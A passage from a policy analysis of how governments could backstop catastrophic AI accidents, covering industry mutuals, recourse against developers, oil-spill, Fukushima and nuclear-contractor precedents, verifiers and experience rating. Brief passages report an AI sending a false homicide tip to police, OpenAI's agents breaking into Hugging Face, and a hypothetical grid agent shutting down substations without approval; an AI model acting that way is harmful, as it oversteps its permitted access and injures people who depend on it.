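Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. Opponents distrust the companies' motives, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

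The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Agreeing to share information about attacks restricts competition very little, while agreeing to train smaller models restricts it directly. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that AI companies agree to limit the development of more powerful models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). Such limits could reduce danger, but prices may also rise when competitors restrict output together. A mutual might therefore find it much easier to influence how carefully its members work than how far they scale.

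Developers have begun to organize without sharing losses. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These steps mostly have each company checking itself, although Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

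The White House has already gone beyond voluntary measures in one respect. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the administration said companies must report security incidents and repair any harm (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Peer reviewers could use such reports in their reviews.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September. Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn writes that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The planning became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much as INPO was formed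 after an accident. The body resembles INPO more than NEIL, since its reported functions do not include paying for a member's accident.

### Developers outside the pool

The new body's first round of evaluations is expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A voluntary mutual would leave out the same developers. Congress could make membership a condition of selling frontier models in the United States, but it would have little power over a foreign company that published its weights and had no American assets.

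Somebody would still have to pay for an outsider's accidents. A sixth developer outside the pool might have the same 0.5 percent annual chance of causing a $50 billion accident. If the five members covered the same $40 billion layer for it, each would expect to pay another $40 million a year for a company it could not inspect. Excluding outsiders would spare members that cost, but outsiders could still undercut them because they would not have to pay assessments or meet safety requirements.

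## Can the government pay victims first and recover the money from the developer?

If the government has a right of recourse, it can bill a developer after an accident even if the developer has joined no industry pool. After the blackout, families and factories could apply to a federal fund, show what they had lost and be paid within months. The fund could then spend years establishing what the agent did and pursuing the company that built it. Victims would have had a reliable payer, and the developer would have gained only more time to pay if the fund recovered everything, but free insurance at taxpayers' expense if it recovered nothing.

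### What the government would have to prove

With subrogation, the government gets only the rights that each victim it pays had against the developer. If the victim would have had to prove negligence, the government must prove it too. A cap on what victims can claim also limits what the government can recover.

Subrogation works for a fund that pays victims, but it works poorly when the government has agreed to indemnify the developer. Under ordinary insurance law, an insurer generally can't use subrogation to recover from its own customer for a loss it agreed to cover. A government that had promised to pay the developer's damages would be in much the same position. A backstop law therefore has to specify when the government may recover its money from the developer.

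A statutory right of recourse creates a new debt, and Congress can choose when the developer owes it. Congress could require proof of gross negligence, or only proof that the developer's model caused the damage. Cost recovery covers what the government spends on the emergency itself, such as paying engineers to restart the grid.

| Route | What the government collects | What it must prove |
|---|---|---|
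| Subrogation | Payments to victims | Whatever the victims would have had to prove |
| Statutory recourse | Payments to victims, or on the developer's behalf | The conditions written into the law |
| Cost recovery | Its own emergency spending | The spending, and that the law makes the developer responsible for it |

### How much fault should recourse require?

The hypothetical developer from the earlier example has a $10 billion retention and free cover above it. A $60 million safeguard would halve its 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, but the developer doesn't buy it because it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $25 million.

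Suppose the government can now reclaim its $40 billion if it proves a certain degree of fault. The table uses hypothetical probabilities that the government would succeed against a developer without the safeguard. A developer with the safeguard counts as careful, so the government can recover money from it only under the strict rule.

| What triggers recourse | Chance of recovery without the safeguard | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it |
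|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the damage (strict) | 100% | $250 million | $185 million |
| Ordinary negligence | 60% | $170 million | $85 million |
| Gross negligence | 10% | $70 million | $85 million |
| Willful misconduct | 1% | $52 million | $85 million |

The developer buys the safeguard only under the first two rules. Under a fault rule, the safeguard is worth its price only if the chance of recovery exceeds 17.5 percent.

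Under the rules that work, however, the government takes back most or all of what the indemnity gave. Under strict recourse, the developer pays the full $50 billion, as it would with no backstop. Recourse for ordinary negligence can make an indemnity worthless, because if developers are liable only when they are negligent, the government would reclaim everything it paid on their behalf. Recourse for willful misconduct preserves the indemnity's value but will hardly ever apply, because almost nobody causes an accident intentionally.

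Strict recourse would defeat the purpose of a backstop meant to draw companies into an industry they would otherwise avoid, but it does not interfere with making sure that victims are paid. Compensating victims is the stronger reason for an AI backstop, which favors strict recourse.

Strict recourse is also the only rule under which a developer's expected loss rises much with its scale. If a developer with the safeguard doubled its scale, and this doubled its chance of this accident, its expected loss would rise by $125 million a year under strict recourse but by only $25 million under the fault rules.

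Recourse can at best restore the incentives of ordinary liability. After the trillion-dollar accident, the developer would have only $90 billion left to repay the $990 billion the government had paid.

### A fund that bills oil companies

The United States has used strict recourse for oil spills since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The owner or operator of the ship or facility is strictly liable, with a few defenses such as an act of war. Most claimants go to that company first. If it hasn't settled the claim within 90 days, they can apply to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which has been funded mainly by a tax on oil.

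The government can then recover its response costs and the claims it has paid, and the money goes back into the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). A company can also carry out the cleanup at its own expense under federal direction. This option would be useful for AI, since a developer will usually know better than any agency how to shut down its own agents.

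But the company's liability is limited, unless its conduct removes the limit. A company that pays more than its limit can claim the difference from the fund, the Congressional Research Service explains.

Recoveries have fallen short of what the fund pays out, and in the mid-2000s it could not have sustained itself without tax revenue. In many spills, the government couldn't find the company responsible, or the company couldn't pay, had a defense, or was protected by a liability limit. Strict liability means the government doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it still needs a company that can pay.

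The fund is also small compared with the losses from an AI catastrophe. Congress limits how much the fund can spend on one incident so that a single spill won't empty it, and raised that limit to $1.5 billion in a defense act for fiscal year 2023. A fund with the same limit would cover 5 percent of the $30 billion blackout.

### What TEPCO repays for Fukushima

Japan's scheme for the Fukushima disaster is much larger, and the government doesn't have to win a lawsuit to be repaid. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator strictly liable without a cap, so the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owed compensation for all the damage. Before the accident, the government had agreed to indemnify TEPCO for a limited amount, which came to ¥188.9 billion. That has covered less than 2 percent of what TEPCO has needed for compensation.

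For the rest, Japan's parliament created a public body in 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). TEPCO still pays the victims, but NDF gives it the money beforehand. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports a grant of ¥5.8 billion in July, after the company's 171st request. This brought the total from NDF to about ¥11.55 trillion.

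NDF recovers the money through annual charges. Nuclear operators pay a general contribution, and TEPCO also pays a special one. NDF sets the amounts every year with ministerial approval. NDF and TEPCO's January 2026 business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画*, assumes that TEPCO will pay about ¥100 billion a year in special contributions and ¥67.6 billion in general ones.

At that rate, TEPCO would take 69 years to pay as much as it has received. At 4 percent interest, those 69 years of payments are worth about ¥3.9 trillion today, a third of the grants. Other operators' contributions are meant to help close the gap, so companies with no part in the accident are paying for some of it.

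The special contribution also depends on what TEPCO can afford. TEPCO reported that the contribution fell in the year to March 2025, when the company made a profit of ¥161.2 billion. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reported that the company lost ¥454.2 billion the following year, after charges of more than ¥900 billion for dismantling the ruined plant. The planned ¥100 billion is about 1.6 percent of that year's revenue. A charge set this way keeps the debtor in business, but a company that expected such treatment before an accident would count on paying much less than it owed.

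The government hoped to recover another ¥4 trillion in decontamination costs by selling TEPCO shares at a profit. NDF holds more than half of the votes in the company. NDF and TEPCO say the company would have to be worth ¥7.5 trillion for this to work, which would require earning about ¥450 billion a year. They admit they do not yet see how to achieve this.

The plan also assumes that TEPCO will restart reactors at another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from February 2026. The state is therefore relying on income from nuclear power to recover the cost of a nuclear accident. If an AI developer owed the government tens of billions of dollars, officials might likewise need the developer to release new models so that it could repay the debt.

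A debt of this kind could slow a developer down after an accident. TEPCO has cut investment in growth to practically nothing because its cash flow is negative, though this is partly due to competition and rising costs. The debt would slow scaling too late to prevent the first catastrophe, unless developers anticipated it and scaled more slowly beforehand.

### The contractors who refused recourse

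The U.S. Energy Department relies on private contractors to run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, and it must indemnify them even for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Congress spent much of the 1980s debating whether the department should be able to recover the money from them. Brown (2021) recounts the debate in detail in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. He wrote it for a group of the contractors and takes their side.

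In June 1985, environmental groups proposed that the department compensate victims in full and then sue any contractor whose negligence had caused the accident. That October, a department official told senators that it would not object to such suits in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Contractors began to lobby hard against the idea, arguing that courts could not reliably tell one degree of negligence from another, so every accident would lead to more litigation. By February 1986, the department had changed its position, calling "gross negligence" and "willful misconduct" legally imprecise and warning that contractors might withdraw.

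The House rejected an amendment on recourse and civil penalties by 226 votes to 193 in July 1987. The Senate set aside a recourse amendment by 53 to 41 in March 1988, even though Senator Dale Bumpers had narrowed it so that a contractor could lose no more than its award fee. Under that limit, a contractor would have risked its earnings from the contract but not its survival.

Congress settled for fines in the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*, which let the department fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for safety violations but exempted seven nonprofits. A single violation that lasted all year would have cost a contractor $36.5 million, about half a percent of the $7.3 billion in cover. One advantage of fines over recourse is that the department can impose them before anybody gets hurt.

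The House tried again between 2001 and 2005 with a much weaker provision. It would have applied only to intentional misconduct by a corporate officer, manager or superintendent, and the government could have recovered no more than the contractor's profit from the contract. House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final law. Brown reports that the indemnity had cost about $1.5 million by the late 1980s, and that the department later paid about $78 million to settle a case over its Fernald plant in Ohio. No catastrophe has occurred that would show whether the missing right of recourse matters.

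It's hard to know how many contractors would have left. Probe International's *Act limiting nuclear liability heads for home strait* (1988) says some were threatening to refuse contracts while the old law had lapsed. The University of California agreed to keep running three laboratories, but only under a different federal power, so its decision doesn't show that contractors would have worked without protection. Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 provides better evidence against the contractors. It noted that procurement rules limited indemnities for Defense Department contractors in cases of willful misconduct, so those contractors accepted a condition that the Energy Department's contractors had called unworkable.

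The Department of Energy (2023) still maintains that its indemnity supports safety and has no adequate alternative. But the department needs the contractors it indemnifies to do its work, and in 1986 that need helped lead it to oppose recovering payouts from them. A defense or intelligence agency that depended on a frontier developer's models could come under similar pressure.

Many of the contractors worked for small fees or none, so they had a good argument that a liability of billions would be out of proportion to anything they could earn. Frontier AI developers build models for their own profit, so the argument would apply to them only when the government had commissioned the dangerous work.

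### India's claim against suppliers

In India, the argument was over recovering money from suppliers. The country's 2010 nuclear liability law made the plant operator pay victims first, up to a cap. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*, the operator could then recover from a supplier in three cases: if their contract allowed it, if defective equipment or materials caused the accident, or if somebody caused the damage deliberately.

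The second ground worried suppliers most because it applied whatever their contract said. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls the exposure open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. The Indian and American governments tried to solve the problem in 2015 with an insurance pool, but CSIS's *Back in Play* says the pool attracted little interest, largely because companies worried about the cost of insurance and their remaining liability.

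India replaced its nuclear liability law in December 2025. Section 16 of the Parliament of India's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), known as the SHANTI Act, keeps recourse only where a written contract provides for it or where an individual acted "with an intention to cause nuclear damage". A supplier that knowingly shipped a faulty valve to save money would probably not meet the second condition, because it did not intend to cause the damage. The government was still consulting on the rules under the act in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*.

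Under the new act, the operator's liability ranges from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees (at most a few hundred million dollars), depending on the plant's capacity. The central government is liable for damage above that amount. Section 16 gives the operator a right of recourse but contains no provision for recovery by the government, so taxpayers could pay for most of a disaster that began with a supplier's defective part.

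India's recourse law helped keep foreign companies from building reactors there, which is some evidence that recourse can affect how much of an activity companies undertake. It doesn't show that the suppliers who stayed made safer equipment. The law also didn't last once the government decided it wanted more reactors.

### Whose model, and whose decision?

After an AI accident, the government might first have to work out which company's model acted. The blackout could involve the frontier developer that made the model, the software company that built the grid agent on it, the utilities that gave the agent its permissions, and the cloud company that ran it. Eastland points out that developers and users both shape a model's behavior, and that few precedents settle who pays when a model causes harm.

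Each company could blame the others. The developer might show that a utility had switched off a safety check, and the utility might reply that the model should never have been able to shut down a substation. If the government had to prove fault, it would need to reconstruct those decisions from records the companies control. A recourse law could require companies to keep logs of which model version took each action and on whose instructions. It could also presume that a company's model caused the damage if the company had lost or deleted its logs.

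The oil spill law avoids much of this dispute by naming the responsible party in advance. An AI law could do the same by channeling liability to one company. Trout and colleagues note that channeling usually decides only whom victims may sue, and that the company that pays can generally still seek money from the others. The government could bill the frontier developer for the whole loss and leave the developer to recover a share from the utilities.

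If the law channeled liability to the utilities instead, the developer would be in the position of India's reactor suppliers. Under a rule like the SHANTI Act's, the developer would owe nothing unless its contract said so, and a company whose model thousands of businesses depend on can usually write its own terms. Channeling liability to the developer would give the utilities less reason to be careful. The developer's claims against them would restore that incentive only if the utilities had enough money to pay and the courts could divide the blame.

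Even if the government identified the right company, billing it would be harder when outsiders could change the model. If someone downloaded an open model, removed its safeguards and used it in an attack, strict recourse would charge the original developer for someone else's choice. Some would say that the developer's decision to publish the weights mattered more. Congress would have to specify in the law whether the developer must repay the fund, because the person who modified the model will rarely have the money to do so.

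### Collecting from a company the government needs

The government's right to recover $40 billion may be worth much less if the developer goes bankrupt. Suppose the developer has $70 billion of property left after an accident. It owes $30 billion to lenders with a legal claim on its data centers, $40 billion to suppliers and bondholders, and $40 billion to the government. Those lenders are paid first, which leaves $40 billion. If the government ranks equally with the suppliers and bondholders, it gets half of that, or $20 billion.

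A federal statute puts the government's claims first when some debtors are insolvent, but it doesn't apply in bankruptcy cases. Congress could give the recourse claim its own priority, ahead of suppliers and bondholders, and the government would then recover all $40 billion. Bondholders would know about this rule when they lent, so they would charge more to a developer they thought dangerous. However, they would be no better than insurers at judging its models.

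Giving the government's claim priority could also hurt victims. If the fund had a limit and some people's losses exceeded it, the government would compete with them for the developer's remaining assets. Its claim should rank behind theirs, though this would reduce what taxpayers recovered.

A developer that stays solvent may gain by delaying repayment. Suppose the government has a 60 percent chance of recovering its $40 billion after six years in court. At 4 percent interest, that chance is worth $19 billion to the Treasury today. For a developer earning 10 percent on its investments, the expected cost is only $13.5 billion. It would reject any settlement above that figure, and officials who wanted to close the case might accept a third of what the government had paid. If the court added 10 percent interest for the years of delay, the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

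Strict recourse makes settlement less of a problem because there is less to argue about. But the developer would still want to contest the amount. A fund that pays quickly will sometimes pay too much, and the developer shouldn't have to cover every mistake. The law could let the developer challenge the fund's payment rules and a sample of claims, without reopening thousands of settled cases.

The hardest part is making officials collect when they think the country needs the developer. Japan kept TEPCO in business and adjusted the company's payments to its income. A president who thought a leading AI company was vital to national defense could do the same, or forgive the debt. Congress could set the interest rate and repayment schedule beforehand and require a congressional vote for any reduction. Officials could also collect the debt without losing the technology by taking payment in shares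 or selling the developer's models and data centers to a competitor.

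## Would a government really withdraw cover after a safety violation?

Congress can easily threaten to withdraw a developer's cover for breaking a safety rule, but officials would have to carry out the threat after a disaster, when doing so could hurt the victims or bankrupt a company that thousands of businesses depend on. A developer that foresees this will take the threat less seriously.

### How much is the threat worth?

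Suppose the law covers the hypothetical developer's losses above its $10 billion retention only if it has the $60 million safeguard, which halves its chance of a $50 billion accident. Losing that cover would cost the developer $40 billion, the same as having to repay the government, so the same threshold applies. The developer buys the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of actually losing its cover is above 17.5 percent.

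Suppose the developer skips the safeguard and the accident happens. Withdrawing cover could no longer prevent the harm, although officials might still do it to warn other developers. But the next accident could be decades away, while withdrawal would cause layoffs and failing services within weeks. Officials who withdrew cover would take the blame for a decision that mostly benefited their successors.

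The threat to withdraw cover is more believable for the $50 billion accident than for the trillion-dollar one. The developer has $100 billion, so it could still compensate the victims of the smaller accident without the government's help. After the trillion-dollar accident, withdrawing cover would leave $900 billion of damage unpaid, and hardly anyone would expect a government to allow that. A backstop makes a developer less careful mainly by covering losses the developer could have paid, so the threat is at least more credible where moral hazard is greatest.

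### Paying the victims anyway

The main fix is to pay victims regardless of what the developer did, and to withdraw only the developer's own protection. Officials could then enforce the rule without hurting victims, even after a trillion-dollar accident. They would still have to bankrupt the company, and the government would have the same trouble collecting as it does when it sues to recover its payments.

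The American launch program has no such fix. Because the government's layer excludes willful misconduct by the launch company, victims of such misconduct get only what the company and its insurer can pay. People hurt by a rocket that the company knew was faulty could receive less than people hurt by an honest mistake. No launch accident is known to have reached the government's layer, so the exclusion remains untested.

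The Oil Pollution Act handles this better, because a federal fund can pay victims even when the company responsible has lost its liability limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, a company loses its limit if the proximate cause of the spill (one close enough to count legally) was gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Violations by its contractors count too. It also loses the limit if it fails to report a spill it knows about or refuses reasonable help with the cleanup.

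This rule is also easier to enforce because the company pays first. A company that has spent more than its limit on cleanup applies for a refund to the National Pollution Funds Center, the Coast Guard office that runs the fund. If the company has lost its limit, the office refuses the refund. An AI backstop could work the same way, with the developer paying victims first and claiming back whatever exceeded its retention. But if the developer could raise only $20 billion quickly, the government would have to advance the rest and then collect it from the developer.

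### How often do oil companies lose their limits?

The government enforces the rule, at least when the sums are small. The National Pollution Funds Center refused a $1.76 million claim because it found that the owner, Pride Keen, had caused the spill by violating a federal safety rule. A court also denied the limit to ACL, a vessel owner, according to Gard's *US vessel owners cannot contract out liability under OPA 90*. But a careless company can keep its protection. In ELR's *National Shipping Co. of Saudi Arabia v. Moran Trade Corp. of Del* (1997), an appeals court agreed that a tugboat owner had been negligent but still limited its liability to $500,000.

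There is no reliable figure for how often companies forfeit cover. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Historical Finalized Claims Determinations for 2016* lists a $1.4 million limit claim that the fund paid in full and three denied claims totaling about $625,000. It doesn't give reasons for the denials, and the fund can also deny a claim because the company hasn't documented its costs.

Gross negligence has been especially hard to establish. In January 2009, the supply ship *Monarch* hit an oil platform in Alaska as its captain steered through heavy ice in the dark. The ship's insurer spent $2.7 million on the cleanup and asked the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center for $1.9 million back, according to Montgomery McCracken's *National Pollution Funds Center Acted Arbitrarily and Capriciously When Denying Claim*. The center refused in 2014, calling the captain grossly negligent.

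A federal judge overturned that decision almost eight years after the spill. Howell (2016), in *Memorandum Opinion*, found the evidence too weak and found that the office had let companies keep their liability limits after much worse conduct. In one earlier case, a tug's second mate had deliberately steered toward the charted position of a missing platform, assuming somebody had removed it, and its wreckage punctured his barge. In another, a captain had overloaded his boat with fish without checking its stability. The office had called both cases simple negligence. Howell sent the *Monarch* claim back for a third decision.

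The two sides also disagreed about what gross negligence means. The office took it to mean an extreme departure from the required care, or a failure to take even slight care. Howell thought Congress had meant willful, wanton or reckless misconduct. Two years earlier, a federal court in Louisiana hearing the Deepwater Horizon case had read the term to cover conduct less blameworthy than recklessness. Twenty-six years after the law passed, federal courts still disagreed about a term that determines whether a company keeps its limit.

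Deepwater Horizon could have tested forfeiture against a very large company, but BP waived its limit on damages, which was $75 million at the time. The refunds that the government has refused in other cases were too small for officials to worry about bankrupting an important company, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with $40 billion at stake.

### Fines in place of lost cover

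Nuclear contractors keep their federal indemnity even after willful misconduct, but the Energy Department can fine them and has done so repeatedly since the 1990s. Fining a contractor is easier than withdrawing its indemnity because a fine takes no money from victims and seldom threatens the contractor's survival.

Larger fines could influence a frontier developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. A violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. The safeguard in the example costs a covered developer $35 million a year after subtracting the losses it prevents, so a 10 percent yearly chance of a $365 million fine would be enough to make the developer buy it.

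Courts may impose much less than the maximum fine, which is the same whether the violation risks a $2 billion accident or a trillion-dollar one. Losing cover costs a developer more when the accident is larger, up to everything it owns. Congress could use both penalties, with fines for violations that inspectors find early and loss of cover for those that lead to an accident.

### Losing part of the cover

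Congress could also raise a developer's retention after a violation instead of withdrawing all its cover. The table shows how likely enforcement must be before the hypothetical developer buys the $60 million safeguard.

| Retention after a violation | Extra cost of a $50 billion accident | Chance of enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 70% |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | 35% |
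| $50 billion or more | $40 billion | 17.5% |

A smaller penalty must be more likely to be enforced if it is to deter violations, but the government may be more likely to enforce it. A developer's managers will ignore the threat of losing all their cover if they think the government would carry it out only one time in ten, but they will buy the safeguard if they think the government would raise their retention to $20 billion nine times in ten. A graded penalty also leaves the developer with cover it could lose for another violation, whereas a developer that has already lost all its cover has none left to protect by following the other rules.

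### Which violations should count?

A law could withdraw cover for any violation, but a large developer will nearly always be breaking some rule. Suppose it has to meet 200 requirements and has a 99 percent chance of meeting each one on a given day. The chance that it is violating at least one is then 87 percent. It would rarely keep its cover after an accident, so it would have almost the same incentives as under strict liability with no backstop. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to compensate victims, but Congress could do that more simply by making every developer repay the government. Officials would also be tempted to excuse a developer whose only violation was filing a form late.

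If a developer lost cover only when its violation caused the accident, trivial lapses would no longer matter, but someone would have to prove the connection. This could be very hard with AI. After the blackout, the developer might admit that it had skipped a required test but argue that the test would not have revealed the fault. The developer would also hold most of the evidence. Congress could write the law to presume that a serious violation caused the accident unless the developer proved otherwise.

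Congress must also decide who applies the rule. If a cabinet secretary can choose whether to withdraw cover, the developer will lobby the secretary. An automatic rule avoids this, but it works only if it depends on facts that are easy to establish, such as whether the developer had a valid safety certificate on the day of the accident. The *Monarch* case suggests that gross negligence is a poor trigger for an automatic rule. Even with a clear trigger, Congress could pass a law forgiving the developer.

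### Suspending cover before an accident

Officials could also suspend cover when they find a violation, before there are victims to compensate or a bankruptcy to prevent. Free cover above $10 billion saves the hypothetical developer $290 million a year in expected losses across all its accidents, so each month of suspension would cost it about $24 million. Three months without cover would cost it more than installing the $60 million safeguard.

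If the developer kept operating while its cover was suspended and an accident happened, the government would again have to choose between paying and refusing. The law could require the government to keep paying victims during a suspension and bill the developer, or it could suspend the developer's permission to run the model along with its cover.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Commerce secretary stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This could limit scaling directly, since it would apply to a training run itself and not only to how carefully the developer conducted it. But a missed safety test would seldom qualify, because the bill requires a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, defined as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property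 damage. Officials would also have to accept definite losses at a leading company to prevent a harm that might never have happened.

### Who would find the violations?

The current federal proposals rely on private verifiers. CSIS reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year, with further checks every six months. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the verifiers, with a budget of $100 million a year.

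The FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, would narrow the requirement to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under that bill, a verifier could demand unredacted records and access to a developer's staff and systems. It would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad one. The developer would have to describe how it planned to respond, but it would not have to make the repairs the verifier recommended. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. A backstop could go further by covering a developer only while the verifier's latest opinion was favorable. Officials could check that within minutes of an accident,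 but the developer's cover would depend on a verifier it had chosen and paid.

### Would developers pick lenient verifiers?

Weil expects developers to choose lenient verifiers. He accepts that a government could revoke the licenses of verifiers that are too lenient, but says this would require the expertise that the government lacked when it turned to private verifiers. He thinks legal protection makes the problem worse because it encourages developers to do only what earns the protection and to neglect other ways of reducing risk.

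Gregory Allen replies in the CSIS paper that verifiers would need a public license, whereas nobody supervised the credit-rating agencies Weil compares them to. He says the Connecticut and Ohio legislation bars verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they check, and that Ohio would remove legal protection obtained through misrepresentation. Insurers that relied on a verifier's work would still have their own money at risk.

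The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, supports this reply less than Allen suggests. Its bans on employment and shareholding apply to members of a state advisory council. Verifiers would have to show the attorney general that they were independent of the AI industry, and the attorney general would write their conflict-of-interest rules later.

The penalty for misrepresentation is also weaker than it sounds. If a licensed verifier has approved a model, courts would presume that the defendant is not liable for injuries or property damage from the risks the verifier checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would have to prove that the defendant misled the verifier, acted recklessly or ignored a prescribed repair, and that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. Both points would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually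 apply.

Suppose a developer falsely tells its verifier that a grid agent cannot shut down a substation without human approval. If the agent then shuts down substations on its own, the victims may be able to connect the lie to their losses. If the agent instead damages equipment by misjudging demand, the developer could keep its protection despite the lie.

The licensing part of Allen's reply is stronger. The Ohio General Assembly bill would generally require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had approved caused the kind of material harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for approved models that turn out to be inadequately safe. It exempts a verifier that reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, which would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in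 writing.

But catastrophes are too rare for this to be enough. The hypothetical developer would have its $50 billion accident on average once every 200 years, so a lenient verifier could collect fees for decades before anything went wrong. The U.S. House bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was only careless could lose its license but wouldn't owe victims anything.

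Revoking a verifier's license raises the same doubt about enforcement as withdrawing cover. If only two or three organizations can assess frontier models, officials may hesitate to close one. Ohio's bill lets the attorney general give a verifier a chance to fix the problem before revoking its license, if the public interest requires it.

Weil would have insurers do the verifying and make them liable for false risk assessments, but he concedes that for extreme losses an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The Commerce Department could address leniency more simply by assigning each developer a verifier and paying it from a charge on the industry. Developers could then no longer shop around for a lenient verifier, and the government would still get the verifiers' expertise.

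### Would harsh penalties encourage concealment?

Suppose the invented developer's engineers discover that a required safeguard has been off for months. If the developer reports this and loses its cover for a year, its expected loss from the $50 billion accident rises by $200 million. If it says nothing, it loses cover only if the accident happens and investigators find the violation, so its expected loss rises by $200 million multiplied by the chance that they would find it. This can't be more than the increase from reporting. Unless concealment carries a further penalty, the developer has no financial reason to report the violation.

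The law can change this by treating developers that report more leniently. Suppose a developer that reports and fixes a violation has its retention raised by only $5 billion for that year, while one that hides it still loses all its cover if caught. Reporting now costs $25 million, so the developer does better to report if it thinks investigators would have more than a 12.5 percent chance of finding out. Their chance seems likely to be that high after a huge accident, when they can question many employees, but less so if the developer can delete its logs first. It is hard to know how often companies hide violations for this reason, because there is no record of the violations they hide successfully.

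The oil spill law partly follows this approach by removing the limit from a company that fails to report a spill. But a company that knows its own safety violation caused the spill has probably lost its limit already, so this threat gives it little extra reason to report. Such a company needs to face a separate penalty for not reporting. Ohio's AI bill is even weaker, because a developer that hides a newly discovered danger loses its protection only if the concealment helped cause the injury.

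A developer can also avoid finding violations. If forfeiture depends on consciously ignoring a danger, as Howell thought gross negligence did, a developer could lose its cover because an engineer warned of the danger in writing, while a rival that never tested for it would keep its cover. Managers might then discourage staff from testing for dangers or writing down their concerns. The law can reduce this problem by requiring specific tests and records and making it a violation to skip them.

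## Can incidents and near misses decide what a developer pays when catastrophes are rare?

Under experience rating, a car insurer raises a driver's premium after a crash, so the driver saves money by avoiding one. A public backstop could do the same if the government charged a yearly fee. Suppose the invented developer has a $10 billion retention and pays a fee equal to the government's expected loss from the trillion-dollar accident. If the accident has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the fee is $990 million. To reward care, the government has to charge a careful developer less. But even a careless developer will probably go decades without a catastrophe, so the government needs evidence other than catastrophes to tell the two apart.

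### What a clean record is worth

Insurers use a credibility formula to decide how much weight a firm's own record deserves:

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the length of the record in years and Z is its weight, between 0 and 1. The insurer's estimate of the firm's accident rate is

Z × the firm's own rate + (1 − Z) × the industry average

The constant k is the length of record at which the firm's history and the industry average count equally. It is large when luck explains most of the difference between firms' records. In the standard version, k is the variance that luck causes in one firm's yearly results, divided by the variance in firms' true rates. If accidents happen at random, m times a year on average, the first variance is about m. If firms' true rates typically differ from the average by half of that average, the second is m²/4, so k is 4/m years.

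| Event | Industry average | k | Length of record | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion accident | 0.1% a year | 4,000 years | 10 years | 0.25% |
| $50 billion accident | 0.5% a year | 800 years | 10 years | 1.2% |
| Small incident | 40 a year | 0.1 years | 1 year | 91% |

After ten years without a catastrophe, the developer's fee would fall by a quarter of one percent, or about $2.5 million a year. A developer ten times as dangerous as the average would still have a 90 percent chance of getting this reduction. If the trillion-dollar accident happened once in that time, the fee would rise by about $244 million a year. At that rate, the developer would take about 4,000 years to repay the government.

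A developer's past small incidents are much more useful for predicting its future small incidents. If a developer has 20 in a year when the average is 40, the formula predicts about 22 for the next year.

Insurers have long treated large and small losses differently for this reason. *Nuclear Property Insurance* describes a rating plan that gave full weight to losses up to a normal limit and at most 50 percent weight to the part above it. The part above the limit got no weight if premiums over 20 years totaled $12 million or less.

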